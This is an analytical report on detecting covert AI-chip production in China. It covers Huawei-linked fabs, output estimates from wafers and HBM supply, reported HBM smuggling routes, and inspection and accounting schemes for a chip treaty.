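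Service bans can make chipmaking machines harder to track. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from selling new immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese firms, and from servicing the ones they have, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. This would probably slow those firms down, but it would also remove the foreign engineers best placed to notice that a machine had moved. Owners would turn to second-hand parts, which are much harder to trace. The Reuters sources in Daily Sabah said the EUV project salvages components from old ASML machines and sometimes buys through intermediaries that hide the final customer. Many ordinary fabs also buy old parts, and Chinese auction sites were still listing used ASML equipment in October 2025.

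### When a country makes its own machines

Analysts can't use foreign sales records, customs data or service visits to track equipment that a country builds for itself. China has begun building its own immersion lithography machines. The first were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT in 2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026). Some key parts of the Chinese machines still come from Japan, so for now analysts can look for exports of those parts.

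Outsiders disagreed about who was making the immersion machines. Hartware names Yuliangsheng, while Reuters' source in The Straits Times names Aishengna and says that it absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and another lithography firm. The timing was also a surprise, since in June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to reach commercial-scale production of immersion machines in the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing are not commercial scale, so *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* goes too far in presenting the July news as a refutation of that forecast. But a covert fab doesn't need commercial scale, so someone looking for one should care about when the first usable machine exists.

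China is also making more of its other chipmaking equipment. According to a forecast in American Affairs, any new Chinese fab will be able to get half its tools domestically by 2028. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, was almost unknown until it exhibited 13 types of equipment at a trade fair in March 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. Outsiders learned the range of its products because SiCarrier chose to show them. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, cites a report that one memory fab in Shenzhen already runs entirely on SiCarrier's machines. If that is true, foreign suppliers' sales records would not show the fab's tools.

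Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei's Richard Yu has since confirmed that China is developing EUV equipment, without giving a date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up exhibited an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* says the light source is three to five years from commercial use and that a complete machine needs much more than a light source.

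Insiders exposed the prototype, but the laboratory may have been visible long before. CSIS quotes Taylor Ogan, an investor based in Shenzhen, saying that anyone could see Huawei's new lithography site there on Google Earth and that thousands of people worked in it. If this was the same place, satellite images showed the building, but people who knew the project were needed to establish that a machine inside was producing light. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking claims about chip production, and the EUV case supports this. It also suggests that such sources can be slow, since the prototype had existed for most of a year before the public heard of it.

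Finished products are another signal, though a late one. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found that SMIC had improved its manufacturing process, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). Such teardowns would miss a covert fab, which would keep its chips out of shops. China has also blacklisted TechInsights over its work on Huawei's chips, and the Chinese chip association has advised members to be careful when talking to foreigners, according to American Affairs.

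### The plants linked to Huawei

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, warned that Huawei was assembling a secret network of fabs. According to TRT World's *China's Huawei building 'secret network for chips', trade group claims*, Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building three more, with an estimated $30 billion in state funding. The SIA said the plants were in other companies' names, which could let Huawei buy American equipment despite being on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* identifies a logic fab owned by Pensun, a memory fab formerly owned by Fujian Jinhua, and a fab owned by the memory maker SwaySure. The SIA did not publish its evidence. It may have drawn partly on order books, since Mobile World Live lists ASML as an SIA member, but Samsung and TSMC are also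 members and had a commercial interest in tighter controls on a rival.

In an October 2024 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the Commerce Department to act against Pensun, SwaySure and SiEn. Its best evidence came from company records, which showed that a Shenzhen state investment company ultimately controlled SwaySure. The same investor was believed to control Pensun. It also controlled PXW, a chipmaker that Commerce had put on the Entity List in 2022 because of the risk that it would pass goods to another company on the list. The committee also said that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure. The shared investor shows that Shenzhen paid for the plants, but not that Huawei directs them. Some of the letter's footnotes are also weak, citing posts on a Chinese internet forum and a question-and-answer site.

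Some firms also go by several names. Pensun appears in the committee's letter as Pengxinxu and elsewhere as PST, while SwaySure also appears as Shengweixu and SWX. A list compiled from English-language reports could easily count one company two or three times, so matching firms by their Chinese names or registration numbers is safer.

Patel and colleagues combined ownership records with satellite images. They found an unlisted start-up, Pengjin High-Tech, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, and a new Pensun fab beside one of SMIC's. Being so close would make it easy to share equipment, but chip companies often build near each other to share power, gas and suppliers, so location alone proves little. Evidence about staff is stronger. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reports that a special Huawei task force had supported SiEn for two years, during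 which SiEn built two more plants and began test production at 14 nm. SiEn had told its American suppliers that it would not make chips that advanced.

The best-known satellite evidence came in May 2025, when the *Financial Times* identified three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes Planet Labs images of a huge complex, under construction since 2022, whose buildings shared a distinctive style. The newspaper's reporters visited the area, and people familiar with the project told the newspaper that Huawei was behind all three plants. According to TecnoAndroid, Huawei would run one plant, making 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips, and SiCarrier and SwaySure would run the others. Huawei denied links to both firms.

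The images dated the construction well but did not show who owned each plant. DIGITIMES reported that the plant the *Financial Times* had attributed to Huawei probably belonged to SwaySure. It also cited a separate satellite analysis by the Korean publication *The Elec*, which counted three SwaySure fabs. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and operates the fabs that SiCarrier is funding, and says Huawei employees staff them.

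Attention has since moved to memory chips. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, describes a state-backed plant that Huawei and SwaySure are reportedly building in Shenzhen. Xataka's *Huawei está levantando un imperio de semiconductores* gives its planned output as 140,000 wafers a month and says a former TSMC manager is in charge. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) presents it as an attempt to secure HBM for Huawei's AI chips, and reports that Huawei denies the claims. A Chinese trade article from June 2022, cited in the House committee's footnotes, had already announced that SwaySure would build a DRAM plant, with a former TSMC plant manager on board and trial production due in early 2024. The 2026 reports could describe an expansion of that plant or a new one. In either case, the hire was public four years earlier and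 would have given a tracker more warning than any of the satellite reports.

Estimates of the network's size rose from five fabs in 2023 to nine in DIGITIMES's 2025 count and at least 11 in 2026. The estimates cover different companies, so they don't measure growth. DIGITIMES's count, for example, leaves out SwaySure. They are also a poor guide to capacity, because machines can move from one fab to another, as SiEn's did.

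There is strong evidence that the plants exist and that the state funds them, fairly strong evidence that Huawei helps several of them, and weaker evidence that it controls them all. Whether Huawei controls the plants is the central question for export controls, because the rules depend on who the buyer is. It would matter less under an AI agreement, because inspectors would need access to every fab capable of making AI chips. A harder problem for inspectors, which SiEn illustrates, would be an owner who declares a plant for older chips and then upgrades it or passes on its machines.

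### Whether a covert fab could make AI chips today

The Chinese record gives some support to Koopmanschap and Barten's view that a frontier fab is too large and complex to build in secret, since reporters and analysts found a series of large plants without official access. But a list of discovered plants doesn't show how many others went undiscovered. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't work out how big a covert fab would have to be.

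CSIS's figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C give a rough estimate of the computing power one wafer yields. A wafer holds about 80 processor dies, of which 16 work. Each chip uses two dies, so these make eight chips, and about three-quarters survive packaging, which leaves six. Each chip has 60 per cent of an H100's performance, so a wafer yields 3.6 H100e. The table applies this yield to the number of chips needed to reach each training limit in a year.

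| Training limit (FLOP) | H100e for a one-year run | Wafers needed | Share of SMIC's yearly 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 80 | 22 | 0.01% |
| 10^25 | 800 | 220 | 0.1% |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 2,200 | 0.9% |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 22,000 | 9% |

The 60 per cent figure is for running finished models. The chips perform worse in training, so a project would need more chips than that figure implies. A small new line would also have a lower yield, because engineers improve a process by running many wafers through it. If only 2 per cent of dies worked instead of 20, a project aiming at 10^26 FLOP would need 22,000 wafers, or about 1,850 a month for a year, which is still less than a tenth of SMIC's output.

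Such a plant could be far smaller than a commercial fab. If each wafer needs 40 passes through an immersion machine, making 185 wafers a month, the original rate for 10^26, would take 7,400 passes. Hartware reports that a current ASML model processes more than 310 wafers an hour, so one machine could do the month's work in about a day. The plant's size would depend mainly on the need for at least one of every kind of machine, probably more than a hundred in all, and for the cleanroom, gases and water to support them. Research centres run pilot lines of roughly this kind.

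The argument from complexity is better than the argument from size, which is weak. A country without a chip industry would have to obtain all the machines and the people to run them, and the suppliers would very probably notice. Even China could not secretly make chips equal to Nvidia's latest, which depend on EUV. But China has the engineers and equipment for 7 nm, and its chips at that level are good enough to break the lower training limits. The supply of HBM would not necessarily stop it either, since CSIS's sources say Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is therefore too strong for 7 nm chips made in China. A small covert line there would be difficult and expensive, but I know of no public evidence that would rule it out.

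Their fallback argument is that even a small covert fab would be easier to find than a hidden data centre. This is probably right for a separate site, which needs chemicals, specialised machines and a large skilled staff for years before the first chip is ready. The argument fails for a production line inside a known fab, where the extra equipment, power and deliveries look like normal business. A government that controls such a fab could even get the 8,000 H100e in the table without building anything, by taking 1 per cent of the wafers from a working 7 nm line.

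A separate covert fab would become more plausible if China could make every machine for a 7 nm line itself, including the inspection tools that SMIC has lacked, and service them without foreign parts. Domestic EUV would allow such a fab to make much better chips, so each wafer would yield more H100e. Lower training limits would also reduce the number of wafers needed. The most useful early warning would be a domestic lithography machine that leaves its maker and does not turn up at any known fab. Even production of twenty machines a year, which is few by ASML's standards, could equip a covert line, since it might need only one.

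## Estimating and inspecting what chip factories produce

Once analysts know which plants a country has, they can estimate how many AI chips those plants make. Without access to the plants, they rely on wafer capacity, memory supply and prices, and their estimates for one company in one year can differ by a factor of four. Inspectors inside the plants could count the wafers and packages themselves, though an owner could still mislead them.

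### The output formula, applied to Huawei

An AI chip needs working processor dies, memory and capacity on a packaging line. Whichever is scarcest limits output:

finished chips = packaging yield × the lowest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the plants can assemble)

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield

Packaging yield applies to the whole result because a failed package usually wastes the dies and the memory in it.

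Outsiders have studied Huawei's Ascend chips more closely than any others made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It reached the total by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 380,000 |
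| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Processor dies do not limit this total. A 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a wafer holds about 80 such dies. Huawei shrank the dies in the 950 series to about 400 square millimetres, so a wafer holds roughly 140. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A without a defect is e^(−DA). The 20 per cent yield that CSIS gives for the 910C's dies implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and at that density 38 per cent of the 950's dies would work. A wafer would then produce about 54 working dies for the 950, compared with 16 for the 910C.

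If 80 per cent of packages survive, making the 1.07 million 950-series chips would take about 50,000 wafers, or just over 4,000 a month. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and called that estimate conservative. The 950 uses a newer version of SMIC's process, which may have more defects. But even at a yield of 10 per cent, the chips would take up only about a quarter of the capacity.

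High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's AI chip production more than the supply of dies does. SemiAnalysis calculated in September 2025 that SMIC could supply dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, while CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks. Each 910C takes eight stacks, so Chinese memory would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Packaging capacity is harder to check. Epoch AI assumes there is enough, and says its figures for domestic output are upper bounds if there isn't.

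Domestic HBM supply is also the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and assumes Huawei gets three-quarters of the resulting HBM. It treats those figures as rates reached only at the end of each year and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The delay could be longer, since Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months from the start of an Ascend wafer at SMIC to a packaged chip, compared with about three months at TSMC.

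It is also unclear how much suitable memory CXMT makes. The 950DT needs HBM3 or better, and in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria (2025) placed CXMT at HBM2, more than two generations behind its foreign rivals. In spring 2026, CXMT could make HBM3 only in short trial runs, according to Telepolis.pl's *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak*. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, by November it had begun early production of the faster HBM3E and expected volume production by the end of the year, but yields were low. If that is right, few of the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM will be finished in 2026.

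### How far the estimates disagree

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production differ widely even for 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, including 653,000 910Cs, and dismissed a reported figure of 200,000. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for that chip.

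Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000, but it only weakly confirms SemiAnalysis's number because it uses several of the same inputs, including the size of the HBM stockpile. For 2026 the two differ mainly over the 950PR. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips because it considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei apparently built the 950PR around such memory, intending it for the stage when a model processes the user's prompt, where memory speed matters less. An analyst who estimated Huawei's output from HBM alone would miss half of Epoch AI's total.

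Prices offer some independent evidence. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report from September 2026, says that Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). This fits an HBM shortage. But the price of the 950PR also rose by about 30 per cent during the year, so strong demand or a wider memory shortage may partly explain the increases.

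Revenue can also be used to check production estimates. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At the prices buyers paid in January, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion without any 950DTs, which go on sale only in the fourth quarter. At September's prices, all 1.5 million chips would bring in about twice the forecast. The forecast fits Epoch AI's numbers for the 950PR and 910C, but it gives little support for 320,000 950DTs within the year. This check is inconclusive because Huawei may give large customers discounts and may book revenue later than it makes the chips.

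These disagreements are large compared with what a hidden project might need. The gap between 200,000 and 805,000 chips in 2025 equals at least 300,000 H100e, several times the 80,000 that could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a year. Outside estimates can show that Huawei produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is just under 4 per cent, and the top of its range is 6 per cent. But such estimates can't show whether a few thousand chips are missing.

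### Stockpiled dies and memory

The formula assumes that a country makes this year's chips from this year's parts, but Huawei has not done so. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo, despite American export controls. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* cites a count of 2 million processor dies, while SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. If TSMC charged about $10,000 a wafer, Huawei got about 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies. The two counts then imply yields of 50 and 73 per cent, both believable, so the purchase price is not enough to tell which count is right. The difference of 900,000 dies is enough for about 360,000 910Cs.

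Chinese firms also bought foreign HBM before the United States restricted it. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reports that they had begun by early 2024 and that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year. BIS announced its controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, out of a stockpile of 13 million from all suppliers.

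Epoch AI's calculation of how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026 shows how sensitive such estimates are to packaging yield. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and had already made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, those chips used 7.6 million stacks, and the other 2.8 million could make 280,000 more 910Cs. At a yield of 70 per cent, the earlier chips would have used more stacks and more of the remaining ones would be lost in packaging, so Huawei could make only 150,000 more.

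Stockpiles of chip parts can make production estimates too low or too high. An analyst who estimated Huawei's 2025 output from SMIC's wafers would have missed the chips built on stockpiled TSMC dies, and one who assumed that SMIC had made all the finished Ascend chips would have overestimated SMIC's production. Taking chips apart helps show where their parts came from. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the Ascend 910C. When a stockpile runs out, the number of finished chips can fall even if every fab produces as much as before, and an analyst might mistake the drop for diversion.

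Unpackaged parts are a more direct worry. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had access to enough dies for 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 805,000. Any extra dies the fabs made could be stored until more HBM became available. A covert project could collect dies and HBM separately over several years and package them shortly before it needed the chips. A tracker who counted only finished chips would miss this stockpile until the project packaged it.

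### Memory hidden in low-end packages

Smuggled HBM adds to China's supply without appearing in any Chinese factory's output. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises one route, which The Information described in November 2026. A smuggler's chip design firm makes processors too weak for data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages travel to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers and commuters then carry them into mainland China. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away, though many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

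The scheme relies on a gap in the 2024 controls. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* explains that a package combining HBM and a processor is exempt from the licence requirement for HBM sold alone and is regulated by its processing speed instead. The exemption applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", which is hard to claim if the buyer will discard the processor. But a customs officer who sees a slow processor on the label has little reason to check whether the exemption applies.

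The amount of memory smuggled is unknown. TechRadar notes that the report relies largely on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or seizures. One broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. That increase shows that buyers are desperate for memory, but not how much of it reaches them.

Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled supply, which it calls highly speculative, uses companies' published revenue instead. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sent HBM to China attached to useless chips, and both publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI assumes that revenue above the usual level came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged more than that, the same revenue represents less memory. Smuggling by companies that don't publish their revenue would add to the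 total. SemiAnalysis reported on this trade in 2025 and believes it then stopped, because the distributors' revenue returned to normal.

Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, according to Stan. If many of them do, Huawei's own purchases will no longer show how much HBM goes into its chips, and an analyst would have to track dozens of buyers.

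### Counting inside the plants

Inspectors with access would replace most of these estimates with counts. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 plants make leading AI chips. They suggest registering those plants and combining visits with continuous monitoring.

Under the chip production article of MIRI's draft treaty, a central technical body would coordinate monitoring of HBM fabrication, processor fabrication, testing, packaging and server assembly, and track each new chip until it is installed at a declared site. If inspectors could not track a plant's chips, the plant would have to stop making them. A plant that closed or switched to other products would stay under monitoring until inspectors had overseen the change. The article leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of a chip production facility to an unwritten annex.

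A workable method would start with a materials balance, in which inspectors count the blank wafers entering the fab and the finished ones leaving it, and ask the owner to explain every difference. They would have to cover the whole fab, because an owner could hide AI chips by recording their wafers as phone chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, so most wafers on the same lines carry phone processors and other chips.

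Inspectors would next count dies, and the owner could lie about yield at this stage. The 50,000 wafers needed for the 950 series in 2026 have room for about 7 million dies. An owner who reported a yield one percentage point too low would gain about 70,000 unrecorded dies, enough for chips totaling some 14,000 H100e, which is more than a year-long 10^26 FLOP run requires. Inspectors would therefore have to keep or destroy every rejected die, or retest a random sample. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for finished chips, under which broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Extending this rule to dies would prevent owners from hiding working dies as rejects. It would also cover dies with a few faulty sections, which can often still do useful work.

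The hand-over between plants is another weak point. The fab, the test house and the packaging plant often belong to different companies, sometimes in different countries. A chain of custody is a record of who held each item and when, so that any loss can be traced to a date and a responsible owner. For AI chips, the record could start with the wafer's number and each die's position on the wafer, then add a serial number on the package that links to both. Inspectors would seal the containers at one plant and check the seals and the count at the next. HBM would need its own record until the packaging plant joined it to a processor. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice of any transfer of finished chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

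Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent. It allowed 13 years of monitoring at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. This would work much less well for chips because they are so easy to carry. A standard carrier of 25 wafers weighs a few kilograms and, at the yields above, holds dies for about 270 H100e, enough for three year-long runs at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. One person could carry that out, and the HBM smugglers already move packages in luggage. Inspectors at the gate would need to check people and bags as well as vehicles, and the count inside the factory would still be necessary.

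Cameras could watch the points where wafers enter and leave the production line. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, so monitoring on this scale is possible. Staff interviews could also reveal a night shift or a product that the records leave out.

Whether inspectors need to be present all the time depends on the production step. A wafer spends about three months in a fab, so a team that made unannounced monthly visits and counted all unfinished wafers would have two or three chances to find an undeclared one. Packaging is much faster, and a plant could assemble a hidden batch between visits. The case for permanent inspectors is therefore stronger at packaging plants and test houses than at fabs, although packaging plants and test houses are usually less guarded.

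Counting new production would not reveal what parties made earlier. MIRI's draft agreement requires a register of chips in covered clusters and the tracking of newly produced chips. A party could argue that a warehouse of old dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks falls under neither requirement. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's memory stockpile could have supplied 280,000 chips, so an agreement should require an inventory of loose dies and memory on its first day, and an audit of that inventory.

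The draft also allows for limits on how many AI chips parties make each year, so that nobody could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues would permit most sales of chips between members but require consensus on the treaty's governing council for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a chip wears out in a few years while a fab keeps producing. If counting chips proved impossible, they would ban new AI chips. Inspectors would then avoid the yield problem, since any AI die would be a violation, but they would still have to check that lines making phone chips made nothing else.

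### Telling AI chips from other chips

Scher and colleagues consider AI chips easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and matrix-arithmetic units, but in the same draft they say that production is hard to monitor because a chip's appearance reveals little about its function. Both statements are fair, but they apply to different stages. After packaging, HBM is a good sign of an AI chip, and every major AI chip maker uses it, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. In the fab, the HBM has not yet been added beside the die, so inspectors can examine only the die.

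Die size is a useful first test for telling AI processors from phone processors. Epoch AI lists a recent Huawei phone processor at 137 square millimetres, about a third the area of one of the 950's dies. But a designer could split an AI processor into many small dies and join them during packaging. Phone processors also contain small matrix units, so finding a matrix unit doesn't show that a chip is an AI processor unless the unit's size is also known.

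The masks are a better guide to what a fab produces. A mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and every design needs its own set, which usually costs millions of dollars. Inspectors could register each set, determine once what its design does, and then count how many wafers the fab exposed with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes letting fabs make only authorised designs, and a mask register would be a practical way to enforce that. To detect swapped masks, inspectors could pick finished dies at random and compare their layout with the registered one under a microscope.

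TSMC's dealings with Sophgo show why the design check matters. Counting TSMC's wafers would have given the correct total, because the fab recorded them as an ordinary order from Sophgo, but comparing the chip pattern with Huawei's known Ascend dies would have revealed that Huawei was the real buyer.

The 950PR is a problem for any definition of AI chips based on memory. Epoch AI says it has no HBM, while Huawei says it uses a proprietary kind. If Epoch AI is right, half of Huawei's 2026 chips lack the feature that Scher and colleagues list first. An agreement should therefore define AI chips by their processing speed, regardless of their memory, and use HBM only as a quick way to pick out packages for inspection. It should also count HBM separately, because a rule based only on speed would miss HBM packaged with decoy processors.

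### Trade secrets and verifiable manufacturing

This much access would reveal commercially valuable information. Yields and wafer counts show what a fab's chips cost to make. Masks contain the customer's design, and TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with each other, such as Nvidia and AMD. An American inspector at SMIC would also learn which machines the company lacks, and the US government could use this to tighten export controls. Beijing would expect that and might refuse access even if it had nothing to hide.

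The choice of inspectors could reduce the problem, because Taiwan, where TSMC has its most advanced fabs, would find it easier to admit an international team than to admit Chinese officials. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

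*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), a working paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes neutral verification bodies and ways to share data while keeping the underlying records private. For example, a fab could send inspectors a sealed digital fingerprint of each wafer's record on the day the wafer was made. Inspectors would later open a few records at random and check them against the physical wafers. The fab could not rewrite a record after learning it had been selected, and most of its data would stay secret.

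The Oxford paper is mainly about a different danger, that of someone altering a chip during design or manufacture. This matters for tracking because some plans rely on chips that report their own location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a back door inserted at the design, fab or packaging stage as the most serious threat from states, since it would affect an entire production run. Ilhan and colleagues find that no single countermeasure is sufficient and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. The priorities should be different for counting chips. Ordinary phone chips need few integrity checks, but inspectors still have to confirm that wafers said to hold phone chips really do.

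Chipmakers already have commercial reasons to create some of the records inspectors would need. SEMI, the industry's trade association, promotes tracing silicon from raw wafer to finished device, with digital signatures and independent audits, to improve quality and keep out counterfeits. Inspectors could use the same system. But a signature shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was made. If the owner never created a record for a wafer, inspectors would have to find the wafer itself.

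## Comparing chips made with chips accounted for

An estimate of factory output is one side of an account. To find out whether chips are missing, a tracker also needs the other side, which is the number of chips that someone can locate. For one country over one period, the balance is

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retired chips − located chips = chips unaccounted for

Suppose a country starts the year with a million AI chips, makes none, imports 200,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 30,000. It should end the year with 1,120,000. If inspectors can find only 1,110,000, then 10,000 are unaccounted for. Finding more than 1,120,000 is also a warning, because it means that chips entered the country or left a factory there without anyone recording them. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out.

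### How nuclear inspectors treat a discrepancy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used this kind of balance for decades. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors regularly measure what is there. They call the difference between the reported and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or a solution, the difference is almost never zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks inside the pipes.

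Inspectors therefore calculate how large a difference measurement error alone could produce. If the difference is larger, they measure again, go through the records and question the operator, rather than treating the number alone as proof that the state has taken material. Material could also be missing when the difference is within the margin of error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, but a plant that processes eight tonnes a year and measures to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kg without the balance showing it. This is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras.

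Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Once inspectors have a good opening count, the expected discrepancy is close to zero and every missing chip has a last known owner. But plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while owners replace AI chips after a few years and can claim each time that the old chip no longer exists when it still works. Companies had also sold millions of AI chips before anyone proposed to inspect them.

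A balance can also be correct and still miss a weapons programme. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, making it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and it has had no known major failure since. A chip balance that relied only on what owners declared would have the same weakness as the older system, so the production and sales figures have to come from someone other than the owner.

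### A trial balance from public data

Epoch AI's estimates of how many AI chips each major designer has sold, and who owns them, are the nearest thing to a world balance. Koopmanschap and Barten take a total of 20.2 million chips from this data, of which 15.7 million have a named owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese companies as a group own 1.12 million and other owners hold 3.36 million. Epoch AI puts the share of the five largest American cloud and internet companies at 71 per cent, which makes it possible to reconstruct the main entries in this balance.

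| Owner at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100e |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 0.85 |
| xAI, an AI developer now owned by SpaceX | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 |
| Everyone else | 3.4 |
| Total sold | 20.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but they must be H100e. Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates 1 million H100e with about 5 per cent of the total, which implies a total of around 20 million H100e. The figure of 1.12 million for China also seems too low to be a count of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 alone, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export controls. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, so those purchases amount to about 225,000 H100e, which fits within the 1.12 million.

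Confusing the number of chips with their H100e total can greatly change a balance. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, Reuters) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. IDC did not say which models. If they were all H20s, they would total about 100,000 H100e. If they were all B200s, they would total 1.7 million, because the B200, which is banned, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

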